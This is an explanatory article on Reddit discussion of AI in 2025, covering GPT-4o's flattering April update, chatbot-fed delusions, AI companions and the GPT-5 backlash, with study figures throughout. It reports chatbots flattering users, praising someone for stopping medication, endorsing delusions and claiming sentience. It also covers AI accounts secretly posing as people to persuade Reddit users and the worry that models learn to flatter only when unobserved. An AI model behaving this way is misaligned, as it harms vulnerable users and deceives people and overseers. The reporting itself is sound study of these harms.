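# How Reddit discussed AI risk in 2025: flattering chatbots, AI companions, AI 2027 and job loss

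## Where Reddit talks about AI, and what its posts can show

Reddit is an American website of discussion forums, founded in 2005, which more than 100 million people visited on an average day in 2025. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Reddit's users have often discussed how to use artificial intelligence, whether it is getting worse, whom it harms and what it may do next. In 2025 several of these conversations became news. In April ChatGPT users complained that the chatbot had begun to flatter them, and others described relatives whose delusions seemed to grow in long exchanges with it. In August people mourned GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI had just replaced. Forecasters argued over AI 2027, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years, and workers argued over whether they would still have jobs. Journalists and researchers cited such threads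 as signs of public feeling. The threads' value as evidence depends on how the site works and how people count its posts.

### Forums, moderators and votes

Reddit consists of subreddits, forums that each cover one topic and have names beginning with r/. Users start them, and volunteer moderators write the local rules, remove posts that break them and ban people who persist. Reddit itself enforces fewer rules across the whole site. Almost everyone writes under a pseudonym, and some people open a second account for a single painful post. This makes it easier to be frank, but readers can't check whether a personal story, such as one about a husband and a chatbot, is true.

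Readers can vote each post and comment up or down, and these votes largely determine the order in which others see them. An early ranking formula, which Reddit published while its code was still open, added the base-10 logarithm of a post's net votes to a number that grew by one for every 12.5 hours later the post appeared. The first ten votes therefore counted for as much as the next ninety, and a post with 10 votes ranked equally with a post 12.5 hours older that had 100. Reddit has changed its rankings since, but early votes and freshness still matter. A few downvotes in the first hour may keep a post from ever reaching many readers, while a post that expresses a common grievance well can reach people far beyond its forum.

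Reporters who read the week's top threads thus see posts that the regulars have picked. An opinion that the regulars dislike can be common among users but hard to find in those threads.

The regulars differ a good deal from one forum to the next:

- r/ChatGPT draws the general mass of ChatGPT users, who post screenshots, prompts, jokes and complaints.
- r/singularity gathers people who expect AI to overtake human intelligence, many of them soon, and who follow each new model closely.
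- r/accelerate is for people who want that to happen faster, and in 2025 its moderators banned users whom they took to have chatbot-fed delusions.
- r/Futurology has a broad readership for news about technology and society, and its AI threads often turn to jobs and the concentration of wealth.
- r/ControlProblem is a much smaller forum about how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves.
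- r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is a meeting place for people who have a chatbot as a romantic partner.
- Forums about work, such as r/cscareerquestions, r/jobs and r/Layoffs, bring together programmers, students and job seekers, who discuss AI alongside pay, interviews and redundancies.

### From posts to percentages

Hundreds of thousands of Reddit threads are too many to read individually, so tracking how opinion changed across them requires a systematic method. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, is a detailed example. It tracks posts about AI products from October 2022 to December 2025.

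Reddit's official interface for programs returns only about 1,000 posts per query, often the top-ranked ones. The two OpenAI forums in the Delft study averaged nearly 400 posts a day, so a query would cover either less than three days of posts or only the most popular ones from a longer period. The researchers instead used archive dumps, which are bulk copies of what users submitted, popular or not. They took the names of AI companies and products from a public leaderboard, searched Reddit for forums about them and chose 20, which held 849,603 posts. About 181,000 of these, more than a fifth, had been deleted by the users who wrote them or removed by someone else, which left 668,063. The researchers did not collect comments, where much of the arguing happens.

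They then sorted the posts by theme. A language model running on the researchers' own machines picked out every post that named an AI model, about 363,000 posts. It pulled relevant passages from them and summarized these in short phrases. Software grouped the phrases into themes, and the language model wrote a test question for each theme, such as whether the poster complains of being forced onto a newer model. This produced 4,979 themes, many of them near-duplicates, which software merged into 236. Unlike sorting by a list drawn up beforehand, this method can find complaints nobody expected. About a fifth of the posts fitted no theme.

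Last, the language model labelled sentiment in posts that named a single AI model, marking the author's attitude to that model as positive, neutral or negative. It was instructed to count questions, requests for help, product news and jokes as neutral unless the author plainly praised or criticised the system.

To check the software's labels, three people labelled 150 posts by hand. Their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for a task on which sensible readers differ. The software matched the majority label on 82% of the posts, but it labelled too few posts neutral and too many positive or negative. The human readers labelled 82 posts neutral and 42 negative, while the published error rates imply about 65 and 51 for the software. The study therefore probably overstates both praise and complaint somewhat. A consistent bias like this distorts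 the overall level more than the trend, because it affects early and late posts alike.

Allowing for that, 38% of the posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. Among posts about OpenAI, the negative share rose from about 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, with a sharp jump after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Among posts about Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, while the positive share rose from roughly 20% to 35%.

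Rahimzadeh and colleagues also fitted a trend line to each series, because comparing only the first and last weeks can mislead when single weeks swing widely. Each line's slope is the median of the slopes between all pairs of weeks, so one unusual week hardly changes it. The table gives the change along each line in percentage points.

| Company | Weeks observed | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
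| OpenAI | 162 | −1.3 | −18.9 | +18.8 |
| Google | 141 | −1.0 | −11.3 | +14.6 |
| Meta | 140 | +12.5 | −11.4 | −2.7 |
| Anthropic | 100 | +12.2 | +1.3 | −14.0 |
| xAI | 52 | +0.2 | −3.6 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek | 53 | −1.6 | −6.8 | +8.8 |

The last two companies have only a year of data, and none of their changes is statistically significant. Among the other four, sentiment worsened for two and improved for two, which rules out a general turn against AI products on Reddit. In the OpenAI row, the share of praise barely changed, but the share of neutral posts, meaning questions and news items, fell as complaints rose. Users may have grown more critical as the novelty wore off, or people with nothing to complain about may have stopped posting as ChatGPT spread. The study did not follow individual users over time, so the shares alone cannot show which explanation is right.

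Although 86% of the posts about Anthropic's models came from r/ClaudeAI, the researchers found no sign that fans there produced the company's good showing. In the forums devoted to Claude, 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative, compared with 28.7% elsewhere. The sample from elsewhere is small, at 1,342 posts, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance.

The choice of forums is a bigger limit for anyone interested in AI risk. The 20 forums include r/ChatGPT but none of the others listed above. They are for discussing products, and the labels record attitudes to products. A post from a programmer who said Claude was superb and that they would soon lose their job to it could well count as positive.

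*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) looked for trust and distrust, rather than praise and complaint, in 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits, dated November 2022 to June 2025. Trust was modestly more common. The two studies cover different forums and periods, and the Drexel University team's data end before GPT-5 appeared. Their findings are still compatible, because people can rely on a tool and also complain about it. Trust and distrust were also hard to label. Five people read each post, and all five agreed on only a quarter of the 2,227 posts that the team kept.

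### Why therapy can come first and still be rare

Even a perfect count of posts shows only what people chose to write about. This is why two well-publicised findings in 2025 about how people use AI seemed to contradict each other.

The first was a ranking of AI uses in *Harvard Business Review* by Marc Zao-Sanders, who runs a consulting and technology company and gathered examples from online forums such as Reddit and Quora. Therapy and companionship ranked first. The second was *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, who classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by machine. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Relationships and personal reflection, the category closest to therapy, made up 1.9% of messages.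 David Deming, one of the economists, wrote in the newsletter forklightning that the ranking's top place was "not true at all in our data."

The two findings are closer than they look. Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, pointed out that therapy and companionship accounted for only about 4% of the forum examples. That was enough to rank first because the examples were divided into well over 100 categories. Writing, for instance, was split across at least 20 of the top 100 entries, whereas the ChatGPT study counted it as one group, with 28% of messages. Merging those 20 entries would very likely move therapy out of first place, even with the same examples.

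That leaves 4% against 1.9%, but the two figures count different things. The ChatGPT study counted messages, while the ranking counted uses that somebody thought worth describing in public. Hardly anyone posts on Reddit that a chatbot fixed the grammar in an email, but someone it talked through a divorce may write about it at length. Zao-Sanders argues that forums capture strength of feeling, and that pseudonyms let people disclose things they would keep out of a survey. Both points are fair, and both are reasons to expect therapy to make up a larger share of forum posts than of ordinary use.

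Usage records also have gaps. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* notes that the study left out under-18s, people who were not logged in, and business and education accounts. The study also covered only ChatGPT, not companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika. Its classifier gave each message one topic, using up to ten earlier messages for context, so a request for help with a letter to an estranged sister might reasonably be classified only as writing.

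At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still more than 47 million. The share of messages also doesn't tell us the share of people. If every user sent 50 messages a week and one of them concerned a private trouble, the category would make up 2% of messages but include every user. Surveys are better for counting people, and by July 2026 the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) had reported growth in this kind of use in Britain.

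Repeated Reddit posts about a harm, like those in 2025, are good evidence that it happens to some people and matters to them, but poor evidence of how often it happens. Estimating its frequency requires usage records, clinical reports or polls.

### Posts that no person wrote

All these methods rely on the assumption that a post records what a person thinks. Rahimzadeh and colleagues concede that AI may have written some of the posts they studied and that they could not tell which. An episode in r/changemyview showed how hard it can be to tell. The forum has more than 3.8 million members, and people use it to post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it.

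From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts on r/changemyview to test whether AI-generated replies changed people's minds, as the software developer Simon Willison recounted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). The researchers read the replies before posting them but did not tell the users or moderators about the experiment. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* put the number of comments above 1,700. In some of them, the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

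The researchers told the moderators about the experiment by email, and the moderators, whose rules forbid AI-generated comments, made it public on 26 April 2025. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reprinted a passage in which the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quoted Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, calling the experiment "improper and highly unethical". He also said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a warning but stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). By 30 April, a Swiss news site had reported that the researchers had withdrawn the study.

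The Zurich accounts' 1,700 comments in four months were a very small share of Reddit's traffic, and nothing suggests that bots wrote much of the site's discussion of AI in 2025. Individual posts could still be fabricated, however. The Zurich accounts relied on first-person testimony, as did many of that year's most affecting threads about chatbots. The moderators learned of these accounts only because the people running them wrote in, which a marketer or a hoaxer would have had no reason to do.

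## The flattering GPT-4o update in April and the reports of "AI psychosis"

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The company expected a subtle change and did not announce it, but Reddit users noticed almost at once. In *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user listed the complaints that had risen to the top of Reddit in the previous 12 hours. One poster said the model had taken fewer than six messages to accept them as a prophet sent by God. Another asked whether ChatGPT was "love bombing" them.

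Screenshots spread the complaint beyond Reddit. Willison's favourite example in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) was a post about a joke business plan to sell "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan genius and, according to the poster, said it was worth investing $30,000 of their money. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) quoted a more worrying reply to a Reddit user who had told ChatGPT about a decision to stop taking medication: "I am so proud of you, and I honor your journey."

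According to YourTango's *People Are Developing Delusions & 'Psychosis' From Using ChatGPT As A Spiritual Guide* (2025), that user was running an experiment to prove a point. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described another user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and was praised for clear thinking. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) described another who pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations celebrating hunger. The model could not detect the pretense, so these were fair tests of what it would write to someone in trouble, but they don't show that anyone came to harm. For evidence of harm, readers have to rely on personal accounts. One woman told the news site Futurism that her sister had managed schizophrenia with medication for years but stopped taking it after ChatGPT told her the diagnosis was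 wrong.

On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reported. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

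### How the update came to flatter

On 29 April, OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, then answered users' questions in a Reddit AMA ("ask me anything") thread. According to VentureBeat, she said that system prompts were too blunt a tool to teach a model to disagree gracefully, and that some users had liked the effusive, emoji-filled personality.

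The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and is much more informative. To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. One signal might track correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal therefore affects how the model behaves.

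The April update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. But people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, so the new signal could reward agreement as well as quality. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not publish the weights or any experiment that removed one change at a time.

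Testing didn't stop the update, for several reasons:

- OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.
- Some of the expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy.
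- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it.

OpenAI released the update on the strength of the A/B test despite testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The test was poorly suited to catching the flattery because it partly relied on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it. A user who enjoys being called brilliant will reward flattery in training and approve of it again in testing. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

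The system prompt may also have contributed. Goldman reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published what he said were the old and new versions. The old one told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, doubted that such instructions could solve the problem. He warned that training a model not to flatter might only teach it not to flatter when people would notice.

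### The "Chatgpt induced psychosis" thread

In the same week, a teacher published a post on r/ChatGPT titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". She wrote that her partner of seven years believed ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe, and that it talked to him as if he were the next messiah. He had told her he would probably leave her if she didn't start using it too. Others replied with similar stories about people close to them, some of whom thought ChatGPT was God or their gateway to God, according to VICE's *ChatGPT Is Giving People Extreme Spiritual Delusions*. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* quoted a Reddit user with schizophrenia, stable on medication, who disliked that ChatGPT would "continue to affirm me" during a psychotic episode.

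Miles Klee, a reporter at Rolling Stone, contacted some of the people in the thread and published their stories on 4 May. The teacher told him that her partner first used ChatGPT to organise his day. About five weeks later he believed he was a "spiral starchild" and "river walker", names the chatbot had given him. A 41-year-old woman said her marriage had ended after her husband became absorbed in conspiratorial exchanges with ChatGPT.

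Other outlets soon retold the Rolling Stone article, so much of the May coverage rested on the same few families, and the number of articles is a poor guide to the number of cases. Some of the retellings were also inaccurate. Tangermann, for instance, wrote that the 41-year-old's husband received the "spiral starchild" messages, while YourTango wrote that the teacher's partner did.

The moderators of the pro-AI forum r/accelerate provided separate evidence. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, published in June, reported that they had been quietly banning users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. They had banned "over 100" and had seen an uptick that month. One moderator called language models "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" (glazing is slang for excessive flattery). The moderators were AI enthusiasts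 with no obvious reason to make chatbots look bad, but they were judging strangers by their posts. A moderator can't tell a person with a delusion from one with an odd theory, or from someone pasting in chatbot text as a joke.

### Did the April update cause the delusions?

The timing rules out the April update as the origin of the best-known cases. If the teacher's partner took five weeks to reach the state she described in late April, the change in him began in March. The 41-year-old's husband told her his theories at a courthouse earlier in the year, during divorce proceedings. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.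 Another case predates ChatGPT. According to McGill University, Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, thought he was a Sith assassin from *Star Wars*, and his companion on the chatbot app Replika played along.

An earlier update is a more plausible cause. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners announced that they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot. Many then posted manifestos the chatbot had written, full of talk of spirals and recursion. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few until March and a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly among GPT-4o users. She suspects that an update of 27 March caused the rise. Some users credited ChatGPT's new ability to draw on past chats, but that arrived on 10 April, after the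 rise had begun. Lopez searched by hand and did not publish a count, so the date of the rise is approximate. She also considers psychosis the exception among these users.

The flattery may have started before the April update, since Altman referred to "the last couple of" updates and SiliconANGLE traced Reddit complaints about ChatGPT's "praise bias" to the beginning of the year. If the March update was to blame, the rollback may not have removed the problem, because OpenAI said it had gone back to the previous version, which seems to have been the March one. However, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identified the restored version as one from November 2024.

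Later reports of harm also cluster in 2025, but over several months, whereas the update lasted only a few days. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed accounts of harm sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Of the 86 accounts that gave a date, most put the start of the harm between April and September 2025. The researchers mention the flattering update, the new memory feature and the growth in chatbot use as possible reasons. The survey also opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent harm best. The April version could have made some of these cases worse, but nobody has shown that it did.

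### Does flattery feed delusion?

A chatbot's tendency to agree could feed the problem even if one update did not start it. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as "vaccines are safe", and starts out undecided. In each round she states an opinion chosen at random, with probabilities set by her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

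Each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. If an undecided user thinks the chatbot picks its evidence at random, a single report that vaccines are dangerous makes her 60% confident in that false claim. She would be more than 99% confident after seeing twelve more reports supporting the claim than opposing it. An impartial chatbot rarely produces such a lead, because 60% of its reports favour the truth.

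A flattering chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated. Even if it can only report true facts, it can choose between two of them. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the truth, so the chance that at least one favours the falsehood is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Once the user leans the wrong way, most of what she hears will therefore confirm her opinion, making her more likely to state it again.

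The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery. When the chatbot always flattered and was free to invent evidence, half of the users became 99% sure of the falsehood. Flattery in just a tenth of replies raised the rate above that of an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. Warning users, so that they could estimate how much the chatbot flattered and discount its replies, did not eliminate them either. Warned users were most at risk from moderate flattery, because heavy flattery was easier to detect. With both measures in place, the risk still exceeded the baseline when the chatbot flattered in at least a fifth of its replies.

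This shows that a user can spiral without being foolish or ill, but it is weak evidence of how often people spiral. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, while most people also have friends, doctors and search engines. Good evidence would also change her mind, so her false belief is not a delusion in the psychiatric sense, which is a belief that contrary evidence doesn't shift.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' accounts, had suffered psychological harm. About four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message, and its labels matched those of the majority of human readers on 78% of a test sample. 15.5% of the users' messages were labelled as showing delusional thinking, and 21.2% of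 the chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting at sentience. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy (the paper's introduction gives the figure as more than 80%).

The sycophancy figure is less damning than it looks because it includes summaries of what the user had said, which a good listener also offers. It is more telling that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in only 56% of their responses to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm.

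The logs show chatbots endorsing delusions and adding to them, which relatives could only allege in their posts. Whether the chatbots started the delusions is not clear from the logs. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users, so we can't tell whether these people received more flattery than anyone else.

The 185 support-group accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed cover more people in less detail. Of these, 95 came from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 accounts, and 50 of those described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The true share could be higher, since relatives may never have seen the chats and their questionnaire did not ask about validation. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. Four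 accounts described a death by suicide.

Earlier mental illness appeared in 32.4% of all 185 reports, but this may understate how common it was because the relatives' questionnaire did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people writing about themselves, 54.7% reported a psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8.4% reported a psychotic disorder. Nobody verified the accounts, and everyone who sent one already believed that a chatbot had done harm. The researchers therefore treat their results as an early warning, not as evidence of cause or of how common the problem is.

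The choice of model affects how a chatbot handles such beliefs. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies over 20 turns. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o produced about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, including flattery and reinforcement of delusions. GPT-5 still flattered the user and seldom pushed back. Because the user was simulated, the experiment could not measure how the replies would affect a real person.

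This is reasonable evidence that flattery can sustain and enlarge a delusion. The evidence that it causes one in a person who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker and consists mostly of individual cases.

### How common it is, and whether it is a new illness

Relatives' posts can't show how common these cases are, for the reasons given in the previous section, but there have been two other attempts to estimate this. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 800 million weekly users that Altman reported that month, this would be about 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused these signs, because people who are already ill use it too. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so a service of that size would have many users with psychosis even if it did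 no harm. A single estimate from one period also can't show a rise. The signs are so rare that software that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce most of the 0.07%.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to count new cases instead. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked 4,156 readers whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. They reported 77 cases. Assuming that each reader had about 150 close contacts, he calculated a rate of one case per 8,000 people, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year. The same method gave roughly correct rates for identical twins and people called Michael, which lends some support to the assumed 150 contacts. But his readers are not typical of the public, and they were diagnosing their friends from a distance.

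Alexander could classify 60 of the cases. Nineteen people had already had a psychotic illness, another 19 had major risk factors such as drug use, and 16 had picked up strange ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal. Only six had become fully psychotic with no known warning signs. Counting only those six gives a rate of about 1 in 100,000 a year.

These numbers support clinicians who see "AI psychosis" as familiar illnesses with a new trigger. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, said in comments reprinted in The Week's *ChatGPT psychosis* that chatbots may "fan the flames" of psychosis. Delusions have also long involved the technology of their day. In 1919, psychiatrists were already describing patients who believed that a machine was controlling them. "AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis, and Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions" because psychosis usually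 also involves symptoms such as hallucinations and disorganised speech.

The main argument for treating "AI psychosis" as a distinct condition is that a chatbot answers back. A patient who thinks the radio is sending messages has to imagine them, whereas a chatbot writes new ones that fit the belief. The clinical case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman who was becoming convinced that her brother had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something", and hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. The beliefs are also similar across cases. *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), from the think tank RAND, reports that in 43 cases RAND researchers analysed, some users thought they were in contact with the universe or a higher power.

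Alexander compares some cases to folie à deux, a rare condition in which an isolated person adopts the delusion of someone they live with. Separating the two is usually enough to cure the person who adopted it. If people with chatbot-fed delusions also generally recovered soon after they stopped using the chatbot, that would be a good reason to treat theirs as a separate condition. The accounts gathered so far don't show whether they do. Of the 185 that Morrin and colleagues studied, eight mentioned a recovery, 30 described continuing symptoms, and the rest did not clearly report either.

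## AI companions and the removal of GPT-4o in August

Many of the posts about delusions fed by chatbots came from relatives, while people with AI companions, chatbots they treat as friends or partners, wrote about themselves. Their main meeting place on Reddit was r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, and most who specified a system said they used ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, these people mourned the model, which other users had said in April was flattering them.

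### What people post on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

The forum dates from December 2024 and, despite its name, also welcomes people with AI girlfriends or non-binary partners. It had more than 27,000 members when *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, MIT Media Lab, 2025) analysed it. It had more than 75,000 when *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, University of Toronto, 2026) described it. Hostile attention may have helped it grow. One member found the forum through a hateful post on r/ChatGPT during the GPT-5 launch and was relieved to see similar people.

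Only adults may join, and members must write at least 95% of each post themselves, except in designated threads. The moderators ban politics and also debate about whether AI is conscious, which they say "tends to derail what the community is about." Delusions about chatbots often include a belief that the AI is conscious, so with such talk removed, researchers may find fewer signs of delusion in the forum than in its members' private chats.

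The MIT researchers collected the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. In 10.2% of them, members described a relationship that had begun by accident, most often while using a chatbot for a practical task. In another 6.5%, they had looked for a companion, and the remaining posts did not say. None of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed had set out to start a romance. But an accidental beginning is also the more respectable story, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues noticed that newcomers repeatedly stressed that they had never sought an AI partner.

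The table shows how often posters described particular benefits and harms. One post can count in several rows.

| Benefit or harm | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Support at any hour | 11.9% |
| A safe place to express feelings | 9.9% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% |
| Help through a crisis | 4.2% |
| Emotional dependence or addiction | 9.5% |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
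| Avoiding relationships with people | 4.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |

Overall, 25.4% of the posts described a clear net benefit and 3.0% a clear net harm. One poster with borderline personality disorder wrote that constantly watching for insults made talking to people exhausting, while talking to their AI companion was restful and left them more energy for their human friends.

The ratio of about eight to one is weak evidence about AI companions in general. Members vote posts to the top of a forum that exists to support these relationships, and people who were distressed and gave up their companion have little reason to stay. Although 71.0% of all the posts mentioned no harm, the people who wrote them may still have experienced some. The study's summary describes 72.1% of users as single, but that figure includes every post that mentioned no human partner. In the Toronto interviews,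 five of the 13 people had a human partner.

The percentages are also rough. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled the posts, and the researchers repeated the task with a second model, GPT-5-nano. On questions with a single answer, the correlation between the two models' labels averaged 0.516, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On questions that allowed several answers, the models agreed on about half of the labels that either one applied (an average overlap of 0.506). The disagreement matters most for rare categories, since 3.0% is only 45 posts.

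### From the GPT-5 launch to GPT-4o's retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without notice. People who had companions in the app found a different model answering under their companion's name, and many thought the new model curt and cold.

The next day Altman and members of the GPT-5 team held an AMA on Reddit. A student told him that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites this line as typical of the protest's personal tone. Many others asked for GPT-4o back. Altman also explained that GPT-5 had seemed less capable than it was because ChatGPT's new automatic switcher, which sent each request to either a quick model or a slower one that reasons at length, had been broken for part of launch day. Some of the first unfavourable comparisons were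 therefore with a faulty product, but a working switcher would not have restored GPT-4o's personality.

Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option, but only for paying users. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote about applying for a 13-hour work shift to earn the money to get their companion back.

The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February, and thousands of users protested again (Keeman and Keeman, 2026, *Empathy Is Not What Changed*). The Delft and Toronto teams' Reddit data end in December 2025, so neither team measured how Reddit responded to the final removal. Some companion users had already prepared for it. In late 2025 several told Lee and colleagues that they had copied their chat records and instructions into Claude, Grok, Gemini or a model on their own computer. One reported that the companion on Grok said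 all the same things as before, but was perhaps "a little less poetic."

### How large the backlash was

A Delft study by Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared sentiment towards AI products in posts from equal periods before and after each model's release. After GPT-5 came out, the positive share of posts about OpenAI's models fell by 3.5 percentage points and the negative share rose by 10.3. These changes are very unlikely to be due to chance, given that the study covered 7,588 posts before the release and 9,106 after it. Among all the companies' releases with at least 100 posts both before and after, only DeepSeek R1 had a larger rise in the negative share. It rose by 16.0 points, largely because the service kept failing under the demand.

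Sentiment partly recovered after GPT-5.1 was released in November. The positive share rose by 3.1 points and the negative share fell by 4.3 points, less than half of the August increase. The researchers attribute this more to fading anger than to enthusiasm for the new model. Complaints about removed features, unreliability and censorship became less common, while some narrower complaints about the product increased.

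These figures cover everyone who posted about OpenAI's models, most of them on r/ChatGPT. To study people with AI companions, Lee and colleagues gathered 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. They scored the text using a dictionary of about 20,000 English words that people had rated for qualities including how pleasant they are and how much control they convey. They averaged the scores for each quality by day, then fitted one line to the days before 7 August and another to the days after it. A sudden shock would appear as a jump between the two lines, and a lasting change of direction as a difference in their slopes.

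The immediate change was small, but the trends reversed. Before the launch, the language was becoming more pleasant by 0.00017 points a day on the dictionary's scale of 0 to 1. Afterwards it became less pleasant by 0.00033 points a day, or about 0.03 over 100 days. Words that convey control followed the same pattern. Members also shared fewer pictures and creative prompts, and talked more about changes to the models.

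A gradual decline fits a slow loss of confidence, but it could have other causes. The most unpleasant language was in threads about ChatGPT automatically rerouting conversations to safety models, which OpenAI began doing in September. The decline may partly reflect the rerouting, since the method can't separate the effect of GPT-5 from the effects of later events. The sample could also have affected the slope. Because Reddit limits queries, the researchers collected the most popular posts and the newest ones, and added others by following individual users. They collected the data between October and December, so the newest posts all came from after the launch, while posts from before it were more likely to have been chosen for their popularity. Popular posts on a supportive forum are probably more cheerful than everyday ones.

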